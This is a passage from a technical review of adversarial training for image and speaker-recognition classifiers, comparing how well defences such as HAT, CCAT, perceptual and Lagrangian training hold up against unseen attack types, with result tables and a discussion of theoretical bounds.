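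With γ = 2, AVmixup's training image at α = 0.5 is x + δ, an ordinary adversarial example. If the true class has a target probability of 0.9 at the clean image and 0.3 at the vertex, its target at α = 0.5 is 0.6. For every α below 0.5, the training image lies further from x than x + δ does. If δ uses the full budget ε, half of the training images therefore have perturbations larger than ε, up to a limit of 2ε. A test at 1.5ε would fall within the range that AVmixup trains on, even though it would appear to use a larger, unseen budget.

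Lee and colleagues report substantial gains in robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, and their theory explains why such gains could be real. But soft labels also cause the imbalance that misleads PGD, so a gain measured with PGD or an untargeted CW attack could come from better generalisation or from soft labels having made the attack's search harder. The same holds for any combination of AVmixup with feature scattering, since both use soft labels.

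### Masking checks and the case of HAT

Pal and colleagues conclude that HAT doesn't rely on gradient masking, because it passes three checks taken from the warning signs of Athalye and colleagues:

- Transfer attacks do less damage than white-box attacks.
- Iterated PGD does more damage than one-step FGSM.
- Accuracy approaches zero as the budget grows.

Feature scattering passes all three tests. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, white-box PGD20 reduced accuracy to 70.5%, lower than FGSM (78.4%) or transferred examples (at least 79.8%). Ma and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 255, which lets the attacker replace the whole image, and accuracy fell to zero.

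They also tried 100,000 random points within the budget for each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no errors. Under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 68.6% under PGD. These tests showed no clear sign of gradient masking in the feature-scattering network, yet its accuracy under PGD was about 30 points too high as a measure of robustness.

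A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign, but whether it appears depends on which attacks the evaluator chooses. Square Attack, which is black-box, reduced the feature-scattering network's accuracy to 59.12%, lower than the 64.42% under white-box Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. The PGD-trained network showed the normal order, with 53.10% under Square Attack and 44.75% under Auto-PGD. SPSA did not produce this sign on the feature-scattering network because it was maximizing the same misleading loss. When Ma and colleagues ran SPSA with MD's two-stage loss, accuracy fell to 54.4%.

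HAT's three checks therefore don't exclude an error of the kind that undid feature scattering. There are better reasons to expect a smaller one:

- Pal and colleagues mention no label smoothing, and their formulas use ordinary labels.
- HAT trains against ten attack steps instead of one, and its attack uses the true label in two of its three losses.
- PGD40 and CW40 agree about HAT to within 0.32 points. They differ by 20.65 points for the feature-scattering network in the same experiment.
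- HAT's accuracy under PGD stays fairly stable between 10 and 100 steps.

The agreement between PGD and CW is the most useful of these, because a large gap between them was the earliest sign of trouble with feature scattering. It isn't conclusive, though, since MMA's figures under PGD and CW also agreed closely in Ma and colleagues' tests, and targeted attacks still lowered its accuracy by several points. HAT shares the transport term with feature scattering, and every attack in its table is untargeted. An untargeted margin attack pushes toward one wrong speaker at a time, so with 251 speakers it may never try most of the other 249.

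The natural next test would be an MD attack or a targeted attack towards the highest-scoring incorrect speakers, and it would have to include the PGD-trained network as well as HAT. AutoAttack lowered the reported figures by about 3 points for PGD training and TRADES, nearly 6 for MMA and 24 for feature scattering. HAT would keep its lead if both networks lost about 3 points, but not if it lost 6 or 7 while the PGD-trained network lost 3.

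## Experiments with other kinds of perturbation

All the attacks in the previous section stayed within the ℓ∞ budget used in training. When researchers test adversarially trained networks with other norms, larger budgets, fog or warped images, some protection usually carries over, though less than against the training attack. The training also often lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Measuring these three effects requires comparing the trained network with an ordinary network under the new perturbation, with itself under the training attack, and with an ordinary network on clean inputs. Not every experiment includes all three comparisons.

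### An ℓ2 attack on speaker recognition

Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, used the same 251 LibriSpeech speakers on which Pal and colleagues later tested HAT. They trained one network on equal numbers of clean and PGD10-perturbed recordings, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002. They compared it with an ordinary network, a second trained on FGSM examples, and a third trained with a Lipschitz penalty, which discourages large changes in the output when the input changes only slightly.

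The held-out attack was the ℓ2 version of Carlini and Wagner's original method. Unlike the CW attack of the previous section, it has no fixed budget. It minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · g(x + δ)

where g measures the true speaker's lead and is zero once another speaker has overtaken it, and c sets how much a wrong answer is worth relative to a small perturbation. The attack therefore looks for the smallest change that fools the network. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs:

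| Training | Clean | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | PGD100 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM | 82% | 20% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 96% | 44% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD10 | 92% | 73% | 58% | 43% | 9% |

PGD training was the best defence Jati and colleagues tried, and it lowered clean accuracy by only two points. But accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was just 9%, and they concluded that PGD training was not effective against it, probably because the training had used ℓ∞ perturbations.

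When an attack has no limit on perturbation size, the size it needs to succeed is more informative than the network's accuracy. An attacker who can keep enlarging the perturbation will eventually fool any network, so accuracy partly reflects how long the search ran. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, measured both on the same speakers. The ℓ2 attack reduced an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one to 0% accuracy. The signal-to-noise ratio was 55.9 decibels against the ordinary network and 37.0 decibels against the PGD-trained one, which means the second perturbation had to be almost nine times as large in amplitude. On a standard automatic score for speech quality, which runs from −0.5 to 4.5, the attacked audio scored 4.47 for the ordinary network and 3.91 for the PGD-trained one. Some protection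 had therefore carried over to ℓ2 despite the identical accuracies.

Jati and colleagues found that PGD perturbations at the training budget have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. The ℓ2 perturbations, at 37 decibels, have only about a fifth as much power, yet they fooled the PGD-trained network every time. An ℓ2 attack can change a few moments of a recording by more than 0.002, the limit set by the ℓ∞ budget, and leave the rest nearly untouched. The attack probably exceeded that limit in many recordings, because the same network kept 53.8% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD within the ℓ∞ budget.

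The speech experiments also show how much a baseline can vary. Three groups trained similar networks with PGD10 on these 251 speakers and tested them with PGD10 at a budget of 0.002. Accuracy was about 48% for Jati and colleagues (30 passes through the data), 58% for Chen and colleagues (300 passes) and 78% for Pal and colleagues (200 passes). The different training lengths may explain part of this 30-point spread, which is much larger than HAT's lead of about three points over PGD training.

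### Larger budgets and their price in clean accuracy

If training at a small ℓ∞ budget leaves a network open to ℓ2 attacks, one remedy is to train at a larger budget. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, varied the budget on a smaller task with 40 speakers and 1,283 test recordings. They then attacked each network with iterated FGSM, which is PGD in ℓ∞ without a random start, and with the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack:

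| Budget in PGD training | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.0001 | 98.8% | 55.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.001 | 97.2% | 90.3% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 0.01 | 70.9% | 66.9% | 39.2% | 8.3% | 32.5% |

Some protection remains beyond the training budget. The network trained at 0.0001 still recognised more than half the recordings at ten times that budget, but almost none at a hundred times.

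Training at ε = 0.01 raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 4.4% to 32.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.2% to 70.9%, which Joshi and colleagues considered unacceptable. The network also did worse at ε = 0.001 than the one trained for that budget, mainly because it misclassified so many unaltered recordings. At budgets above 0.01, PGD training did not converge. The 32.5% figure is also uncertain because the attack ran only ten steps for each value of c.

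Adversarial training can lower accuracy under a new attack. Under one-step FGSM at ε = 0.1, the network without adversarial training kept 93.4% accuracy, while the one trained with PGD at ε = 0.001 kept 32.3%. The ordinary network was not robust at ε = 0.1, because the iterated attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Its accuracy stayed high under FGSM because a single large step missed its errors. Still, an attacker limited to that step would have done better against the adversarially trained network.

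### Signal processing and random changes to the input

Chen and colleagues also used three black-box attacks. Two of them, FAKEBOB and SirenAttack, search for a perturbation by querying the model. PGD training raised accuracy from below 1% to 85.6% under FAKEBOB and 86.7% under SirenAttack. It gave no protection against the third, Kenansville, which alters the recording by signal processing instead of optimising a loss. The ordinary and PGD-trained networks both had an accuracy of 0.03% under this attack.

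Adding Kenansville examples to the training did not help either. The network became no more robust to the attack and lost a good deal of clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that these examples approximate the worst case poorly, because they fool the model with low confidence, and that their large distortions impair what the network learns about normal speech. Training on examples of an attack therefore does not always protect against it.

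They then combined PGD training with transformations of the input, and adapted the attacks to account for each transformation. One adds random noise. Another, which they call FeCo, uses a partly random method to group the short-term sound features of a recording into clusters, then replaces each cluster with a single vector.

| Defence | Clean | PGD100 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
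| None | 99.06% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| PGD training | 95.67% | 53.83% | 0% | 0.03% |
| PGD training + median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 0% | 0.17% |
| PGD training + random noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 9.3% | 39.80% |
| PGD training + FeCo | 97.81% | 85.50% | 96.0% | 39.94% |

Median smoothing, which always changes a given recording in the same way, weakened the trained network. The two random transformations helped against all three attacks in the table, including the one that PGD training had not helped against.

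However, randomness makes a defence hard to measure. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so an attacker has to average gradients over many draws. The attacks in the table averaged over 50. Chen and colleagues then tuned PGD on 1,000 recordings and found that accuracy with FeCo kept falling until the attack used about 275 draws per step, where it levelled off at 60.6%. PGD training alone reached 47.0% under its own best attack, so FeCo's lead shrank from 32 points to 14. The ℓ2 attack, which had left accuracy at 96.0%, succeeded almost every time when it had to make the wrong speaker win by a larger margin, though only with far louder perturbations, at about 16 decibels.

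Joshi and colleagues added strong random noise to each recording and fine-tuned the network on noisy speech, without any adversarial examples. Accuracy was 98.0% on clean recordings and 96.9% under the ℓ2 attack, far better than PGD training achieved. The same caution applies to this result, because neither of the two kinds of adaptive attack they describe averages over repeated draws of the noise. A stronger attack might lower the 96.9% figure considerably.

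### Fog, warping and colour changes in images

Researchers have built image attacks that do not fit any norm. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced a test suite for ImageNet classifiers that included four new attacks. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to attacks not used in training, and that the usual ℓ∞ tests measured robustness too narrowly.

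Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, used several attacks from Kang and colleagues to compare training methods on 100 ImageNet classes. In these attacks, an algorithm searches for the pattern of fog, snow or wavy stripes (Gabor noise) that does the most harm. They added attacks that shift pixels locally or change colours. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted each method's training budget until all the networks had a clean accuracy of about 70%:

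| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Pixel shifts | Colour | Mean of 8 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 50.4% | 13.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 55.2% | 14.4% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 40.1% | 17.5% | 34.7% | 50.6% | 16.6% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| JPEG attack | 72.4% | 46.2% | 35.9% | 14.5% | 36.4% | 54.6% | 8.6% | 37.7% | 36.6% |
| Perceptual | 70.1% | 43.1% | 43.3% | 16.2% | 39.4% | 52.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 37.4% |
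| Lagrangian | 70.0% | 46.5% | 46.6% | 17.2% | 42.8% | 54.2% | 35.3% | 34.3% | 40.5% |

The mean also covers elastic warping, random noise and blur. The last two rows are methods designed for unseen attacks.

In this table, the network trained on ℓ∞ examples has between 13.0% and 55.2% accuracy under the other attacks. Its accuracy is higher under the Gabor attack than under the attack it was trained on, so a new attack isn't necessarily harder. Difficulty also depends on the perturbation size the evaluator allows, and there is no common scale for comparing an amount of fog with an ℓ∞ change of 4/255. At the sizes tested, training on ℓ2 examples carried over to ℓ∞ attacks much better than the reverse. None of the five networks reached 18% accuracy under fog.

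The comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, so it can rank the five methods but can't show how much of a score comes from adversarial training. This matters most for blur, where all five networks scored between 58% and 65% and an ordinary one might have done as well or better.

### Measuring similarity with a network

The perceptual method in the table comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020). They wanted the training attack to cover any change that a person would overlook, whatever its norm. To estimate what people notice, they used a distance called LPIPS, which passes two images through a trained network and measures how far apart their outputs are at several internal layers. A slight shift of the whole picture can change many pixel values a lot while changing these internal outputs much less.

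Laidlaw and colleagues trained with an attack that searches for a misclassified image at a small LPIPS distance from the original. They called their method the first form of adversarial training they knew of that could generalise to unforeseen threat models without rejecting inputs.

The comparison by Azizmalayeri and Rohban supports part of this claim. Under pixel shifts, where ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training were weakest, perceptual training reached 34.5% accuracy, more than twice theirs. But its mean accuracy over the eight unseen attacks was only about three percentage points higher than that of ℓ∞ training, and its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was seven points lower.

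Perceptual training did not make the network robust to imperceptible changes in general. On CIFAR-10, a strong attack limited by LPIPS distance reduced its accuracy to 5.1%, compared with 0.3% for ℓ∞ training. These figures come from a paper that proposes a rival method. The budget for perceptual training was chosen there to match clean accuracy, so a larger budget might have given more robustness but lower clean accuracy.

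### A penalty on size instead of a budget

Azizmalayeri and Rohban suspected that perceptual training owed its results less to LPIPS than to the way its attack handles size. They kept the form of the attack but replaced LPIPS with plain ℓ2 distance:

maximise over δ: L(x + δ, y) − λ · ‖δ‖₂

L is a margin loss, and λ is the penalty per unit of distance. The perturbation has no hard size limit, and enlarging it is worthwhile as long as another unit of distance raises the loss by more than λ.

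Over the attack's five steps, the default settings raise the penalty weight on perturbation size from 10% to 63% of λ and reduce the step size to 16% of its full value. The attack can therefore move far from the image at first and then reduce the perturbation. It makes large changes to images that the network classifies correctly with confidence, and almost none to those the network confidently gets wrong.

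If the loss rises by only λ for each extra unit of distance, an attack that goes slightly further, by Δ, can add at most about λΔ to the loss. Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimated λ on several CIFAR-10 networks and got 0.38 for their own method, 0.63 for ℓ∞ PGD training and 1.65 for MMA. An extra ℓ2 distance of 0.5 would then raise the loss by about 0.19, 0.32 and 0.83.

The estimate holds only for small differences in distance, and fog can move an image much further. The slope also predicts the results imperfectly. Among the seven networks with a reported slope, the one trained with ℓ∞ PGD had the second-lowest slope but also the second-lowest mean accuracy under unseen attacks.

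On CIFAR-10, those means cover seven unseen attacks:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Pixel shifts | JPEG | Mean of 7 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 80.0% | 53.4% | 38.5% | 16.2% | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 79.5% | 51.9% | 38.7% | 24.2% | 36.1% | 44.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 78.6% | 45.6% | 51.5% | 19.7% | 60.1% | 47.7% |
| MMA, ℓ2 | 82.1% | 47.7% | 50.8% | 27.7% | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| Perceptual | 80.3% | 43.2% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
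| Lagrangian | 80.4% | 48.1% | 54.2% | 41.6% | 61.4% | 55.4% |

The Lagrangian method leads the perceptual one by 5.9 points across seven attacks, but two of these are random noise and blur, which are not optimized to cause errors. Without them, the lead is 4.2 points. The trade-off is that the Lagrangian method's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is about five points below that of ℓ∞ PGD training.

A mean also does not show the lowest accuracy. The Lagrangian network scored 36.8% under elastic warping, so it could classify at most 36.8% of images correctly against an attacker who could choose any of the seven attacks. Under the strong LPIPS attack, accuracy was 1.5%.

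Part of the gain seems to come from giving images different perturbation budgets. In a separate test, Azizmalayeri and Rohban kept ordinary PGD but reduced the budget for images that were hard for the network to classify. This raised mean accuracy under unseen attacks from 40.8% to 44.5% for ℓ∞ training and from 47.7% to 48.6% for ℓ2 training.

All of these figures are upper bounds, and some are probably loose. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 columns come from 40-step PGD. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban replaced the sign of the gradient with the rescaled gradient, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks dropped by another 1.4 points for ℓ∞ training and 2.6 for ℓ2 training. AutoAttack had lowered the reported accuracy of an MMA network by almost six points, so the MMA row calls for particular caution. The ranking dates from 2021 and doesn't cover methods developed since.

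### Training a network to reject what it cannot recognise

A classifier can also reject images when its confidence is low. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argued that ordinary adversarial training fails on new attacks because it trains the network to give confident answers on perturbed images. That confidence can't sensibly extend to perturbations of every direction and size, and a network can more easily learn to lower its confidence as an image moves away from familiar ones.

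Their method, CCAT, makes half of each batch adversarial with an ℓ∞ attack that raises the network's confidence in a wrong class. It then softens the label according to the size of the perturbation. The true label keeps a weight of

(1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)¹⁰

and the network spreads the rest evenly over all classes. For a perturbation at 10% of the budget, the weight is 0.35, which with ten classes gives the true class a target probability of 0.41. At half the budget, the weight is only 0.001. At the full budget, the target is 0.10 for every class, which amounts to "don't know".

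At test time, the system rejects any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

Allowing rejection changes what the score means. Suppose that a network accepts all of 100 clean images. An attacker can make it give a wrong answer without rejecting the image on 20 of them, and can only cause a rejection on another 60. The last 20 stay correct and accepted. Stutz and colleagues would count 20 errors among the 100 images, an error rate of 20%, even though the attacker can prevent a correct answer on 80. Ordinary robust accuracy does not count rejections as correct, so it could be as low as 20%.

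Whether a rejection is a success depends on the use. A bank can ask a rejected caller to identify themselves another way, but a vehicle that rejects every altered road sign may still have a serious problem.

Stutz and colleagues allowed the other networks to reject images too, so the error rates below can be compared with one another but not with the robust accuracies above. Lower figures are better. They trained all the defended networks on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.03:

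| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | ℓ2, 2.0 | Ten pixels | Border | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.7% | 96.7% | 12.3% |
| Half perturbed | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% | 78.7% | 16.2% |
| All perturbed | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 72.3% | 79.6% | 19.6% |
| CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 23.0% | 66.1% | 8.5% |

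"Ten pixels" lets the attacker change up to ten pixels by any amount, and "Border" lets the attacker redraw a frame three pixels wide. The corruptions are non-adversarial changes such as noise and blur.

CCAT did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training on the attack used in training and much better on most of the others. It did not help with the larger ℓ∞ budget, where its error rate was still 92.4%. It did help on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, where its error rate at twice the training budget was 53.1%, compared with 88.4% for training on half-perturbed batches.

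CCAT's errors are also harder to find. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and counted an image as an error if any of them succeeded. On SVHN, CCAT's error rate was 23.6% under the most effective single run and 39.1% under all the runs combined. For the half-perturbed network, the rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Because CCAT's measured error depends so heavily on the choice of attack, further attacks may well find more errors, as they did for feature scattering.

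The table also includes an ordinary network, which Azizmalayeri and Rohban's comparison lacks. Standard adversarial training reduced the error rate by only about two percentage points under the ℓ2 attack and by 10 to 18 points under the ten-pixel and border attacks. It raised the error rate on corrupted images from 12.3% to 16.2% or 19.6%. The network also became less accurate on clean images, which may explain much of that increase.

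The near-total failure under ℓ2 does not necessarily contradict Azizmalayeri and Rohban, whose ℓ∞-trained network kept 38.5% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack, because the two attacks had different budgets. Azizmalayeri and Rohban allowed an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, while Stutz and colleagues allowed 2.0. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.66, so the attack by Stutz and colleagues could use larger perturbations than any used in training. Whether ℓ∞ training protects against ℓ2 attacks therefore depends on the ℓ2 budget.

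### The effect of the mix and of the training loss

The two middle rows of the CCAT comparison differ only in the share of perturbed images, so comparing them directly tests mixed training on unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, keeping half of each batch clean lowered the clean error rate by 2.8 points and changed the error rate under the ℓ2, ten-pixel and border attacks by at most about two points. With 1,000 test images, differences of that size could be due to chance.

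Results on other datasets were inconsistent. Under attacks on a few pixels, the mixed network had a higher error rate on MNIST (23.9% compared with 13.9%) but a lower one on SVHN (73.6% compared with 89.4%). Under border attacks, it did worse on both. The mix affects clean accuracy predictably, but these results don't suggest that it reliably improves protection against new kinds of perturbation.

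There is only indirect evidence on how feature scattering and HAT perform under other norms. Joshi and colleagues mention HAT but tested only FGSM and PGD training, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Azizmalayeri and Rohban included either method in their comparisons. HAT's training attack has the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 as the PGD-trained speech networks that fell to between 0% and 9% under the ℓ2 attack. Its three losses change which perturbations within that budget the network is trained on, but the budget still excludes the large, brief changes an ℓ2 attacker can make.

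Margin losses have been partly tested. MMA, which enlarges the distance to the decision boundary, averaged 45.2% under the unseen CIFAR-10 attacks, compared with 47.7% for plain ℓ2 PGD training. The Lagrangian method, which uses a margin loss in its attack, scored highest, but it also differs from PGD training in its penalty and the size of its perturbations, so the margin loss may not explain its score.

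A margin loss can even hurt robustness if the training attack stops too early. Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes with the original Carlini–Wagner attack, which finds the smallest successful perturbation. As they allowed larger perturbations at test time, that network lost accuracy faster than the others they tried, because it was trained only on examples that barely crossed the decision boundary.

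## What theory says about robustness to unseen attacks

An unseen attack must fail if every change it can make lies inside a region where the model is already robust. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x allowed in training, and T(x) the set that a new attacker can reach. If S(x) contains T(x), the highest loss in T(x) can't exceed the highest loss in S(x), and a model that classifies every point in S(x) correctly also withstands the new attack, whatever loss, algorithm or number of steps the attacker uses.

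This containment argument is sound, but adversarial training rarely produces a model that meets its condition. PGD only approximates the highest loss in S(x). It also searches only around a finite set of training inputs, while the attacker will alter new ones.

Both gaps can be large. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on a ten-step attack that changes an image's colours. The network's accuracy was 86.6% under ten steps of the attack and 39.1% under a hundred. The longer attack stayed within S(x), but the network had never been robust throughout S(x). Feature scattering failed under stronger attacks for the same reason.

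In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against two attacks at once. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but the better one reached only 61.1% on test images when the attacker could choose either attack.

A certified defence closes the first gap by proving, for a given input, that no point in S(x) changes the label. But Tramèr and Boneh note that such proofs can guarantee much less robustness than adversarial training appears to achieve.

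### Two guarantees and the space between them

A classifier proven robust to attacks in two norms can also be robust to attacks in a third. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) studies classifiers with guarantees in both ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the norm that sums the absolute changes to all values.

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation escapes robustness guarantees of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 12 in ℓ1 only if it changes some value by more than 8/255 (about 0.031) and all values by more than 12 in total. The smallest such perturbation in ℓ2 changes one value by about 0.031 and spreads the rest of the 12 evenly over the other 3,071 values. Its ℓ2 size is about 0.22, so the two guarantees together cover every smaller ℓ2 attack.

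For an affine classifier, whose scores are weighted sums plus constants, protection in both regions extends to every point between them, because the decision boundary is flat. This raises the protected ℓ2 radius to about 0.6, above the usual test budget of 0.5. A neural network's boundary can bend into the space between the regions, and *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models* (2021) calls the larger radius only "plausible" for such networks.

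### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. Their data have two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally common. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x₁, …, x_d is random noise with a variance of 1 around a mean of yη, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

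Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2, so η = 0.02. One classifier uses the sign of x₀ and another uses the sign of the sum of the weak features. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 can barely move x₀ but can shift every weak feature's mean to the other class's value. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change x₀ from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak features, which averages 200, by only 2.

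| Classifier | Accuracy under ℓ∞ | Accuracy under ℓ1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 2.3% | 97.6% | 50.0% |

According to the theorem, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy under the two attacks at these budgets (2η in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1), and a classifier that always answers "+1" already reaches 50%.

The proof needs only one perturbation of each kind. The ℓ∞ attacker takes an input of class +1 and shifts its weak features by −2η. The ℓ1 attacker takes an input of class −1 and reverses the sign of its strong feature, x₀. Both altered inputs then have the strong feature of class +1 and the weak features of class −1. They follow the same distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore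 add up to 100%, and stronger attacks could only lower them.

A second theorem replaces the ℓ1 attack with small rotations and shifts, which can move x₀ to any of N positions among the weak features. The average error is then at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49.

The data model is artificial, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge. Its features are independent given the class, and the attacks remove the information needed to recover the label, so a person would fail too. Small changes to a photograph rarely have that effect. The result also depends on the attack budgets. If the ℓ1 budget were 0.5 instead of 2, the attacker couldn't reverse x₀, and the first classifier would keep 95% accuracy under both attacks. The theorem therefore shows that two kinds of robustness can conflict, but it doesn't prove that they must conflict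 on real images.

### Training on several attacks

To see how strong the conflict is in practice, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on two or three attacks at once. Their "average" method trains on the perturbed images from every attack, while "max" uses only the one with the highest loss for each image. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Attacker's choice |
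|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on both attacks gave the best worst-case accuracy, but these networks were less robust to each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. The "max" network's accuracies against the two attacks add up to 128%, so the trade-off is much milder than in the theorem, where the sum can't exceed 100%.

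Both attacks tend to succeed on the same images. The "max" network's error rates were 34.3% and 37.5%, so its combined error could be anywhere from 37.5%, if the failures overlapped completely, to 71.8%, if they didn't overlap at all. The measured combined error was 38.9%, close to the lower limit. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses extreme cases like complete and zero overlap to describe the trade-off between norms.

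On MNIST, the "max" network's accuracy was only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2, partly because of gradient masking. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.3 seemed to resist ℓ2 attacks too, with 78.1% accuracy under PGD, but a gradient-free search cut this to 14.0%. Its first layer had learned to filter out pixel values below 0.3. An ℓ2 attacker can push a black pixel past that threshold, but the gradient at zero doesn't show that this would help. The ℓ2 robustness that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD on their MNIST network was misleading for the same reason.

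Training on a list of attacks also leaves out their combinations. Tramèr and Boneh combined a fraction β of the allowed rotation and shift with a fraction 1 − β of the ℓ∞ budget. The combined attack lowered the accuracy of networks trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only about three points. For a linear classifier, such a mixture is no stronger than the more effective of the two attacks, because of the same geometry that protects the space between two norm balls.

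### A bound for larger threat models

Dai and colleagues looked for a guarantee when T(x) is strictly larger than S(x), which is their definition of an unforeseen adversary. They split the difference between the loss an attacker can cause and the loss seen in training into two parts:

L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses on new data, and L̂_S is the worst-case loss on the training set. The first bracket is the increase in loss from a larger threat model. The second is the usual gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data.

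To bound this cost, they treat the network as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g, and define the variation of h as

V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This is the greatest distance between the features of any two inputs the attacker can reach, averaged over the data. The bound is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The bound on the rise in loss assumes that T(x) contains S(x), that the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of change in the network's output, and that g's output changes by at most σ per unit of change in the features. It also requires all the maxima to be exact. If h outputs the logits, σ is 1, and for cross-entropy ρ is √2. A variation of 0.5 then limits the rise in loss to about 0.71.

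A model can be poor even if its loss rises little from one attack to another. For example, a network that gives every image the same scores has zero variation, and its loss is equally bad under every attack.

The bound also depends on the variation over T, which the defender doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an increasing expansion function s, with s(0) = 0, such that the variation over T is at most s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h under consideration. They proved that such a function exists for ℓp attacks if h is linear and about equally sensitive to changes in every direction.

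Neural networks need not have a function s, with s(0) = 0, that bounds their variation under a larger attack budget in terms of their variation under a smaller one. The MNIST network's thresholds suggest a counterexample. If every pixel is 0 or 1, a layer that ignores values below 0.3 and treats all values above 0.7 alike has zero variation within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Such a function would then require zero variation under a larger budget too, but a larger budget can still change the layer's output.

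Dai and colleagues instead fitted straight lines to measurements from 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks. For a network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the fit predicted a loss of at most 12.85 at twice the budget, while the measured loss was 2.44. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of 2.30, so a bound of 12.85 is useless as a guarantee. For ℓ2, two of the predicted upper bounds were below the measured losses (1.91 against 1.93, and 1.16 against 1.51), so they were not valid bounds.

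### Tests of variation regularisation

Even a loose bound can suggest a useful training method. Dai and colleagues added λ times the variation over S to the adversarial training loss, estimating it with PGD on two copies of each image. In these CIFAR-10 results, every attacker may also use the training attack:

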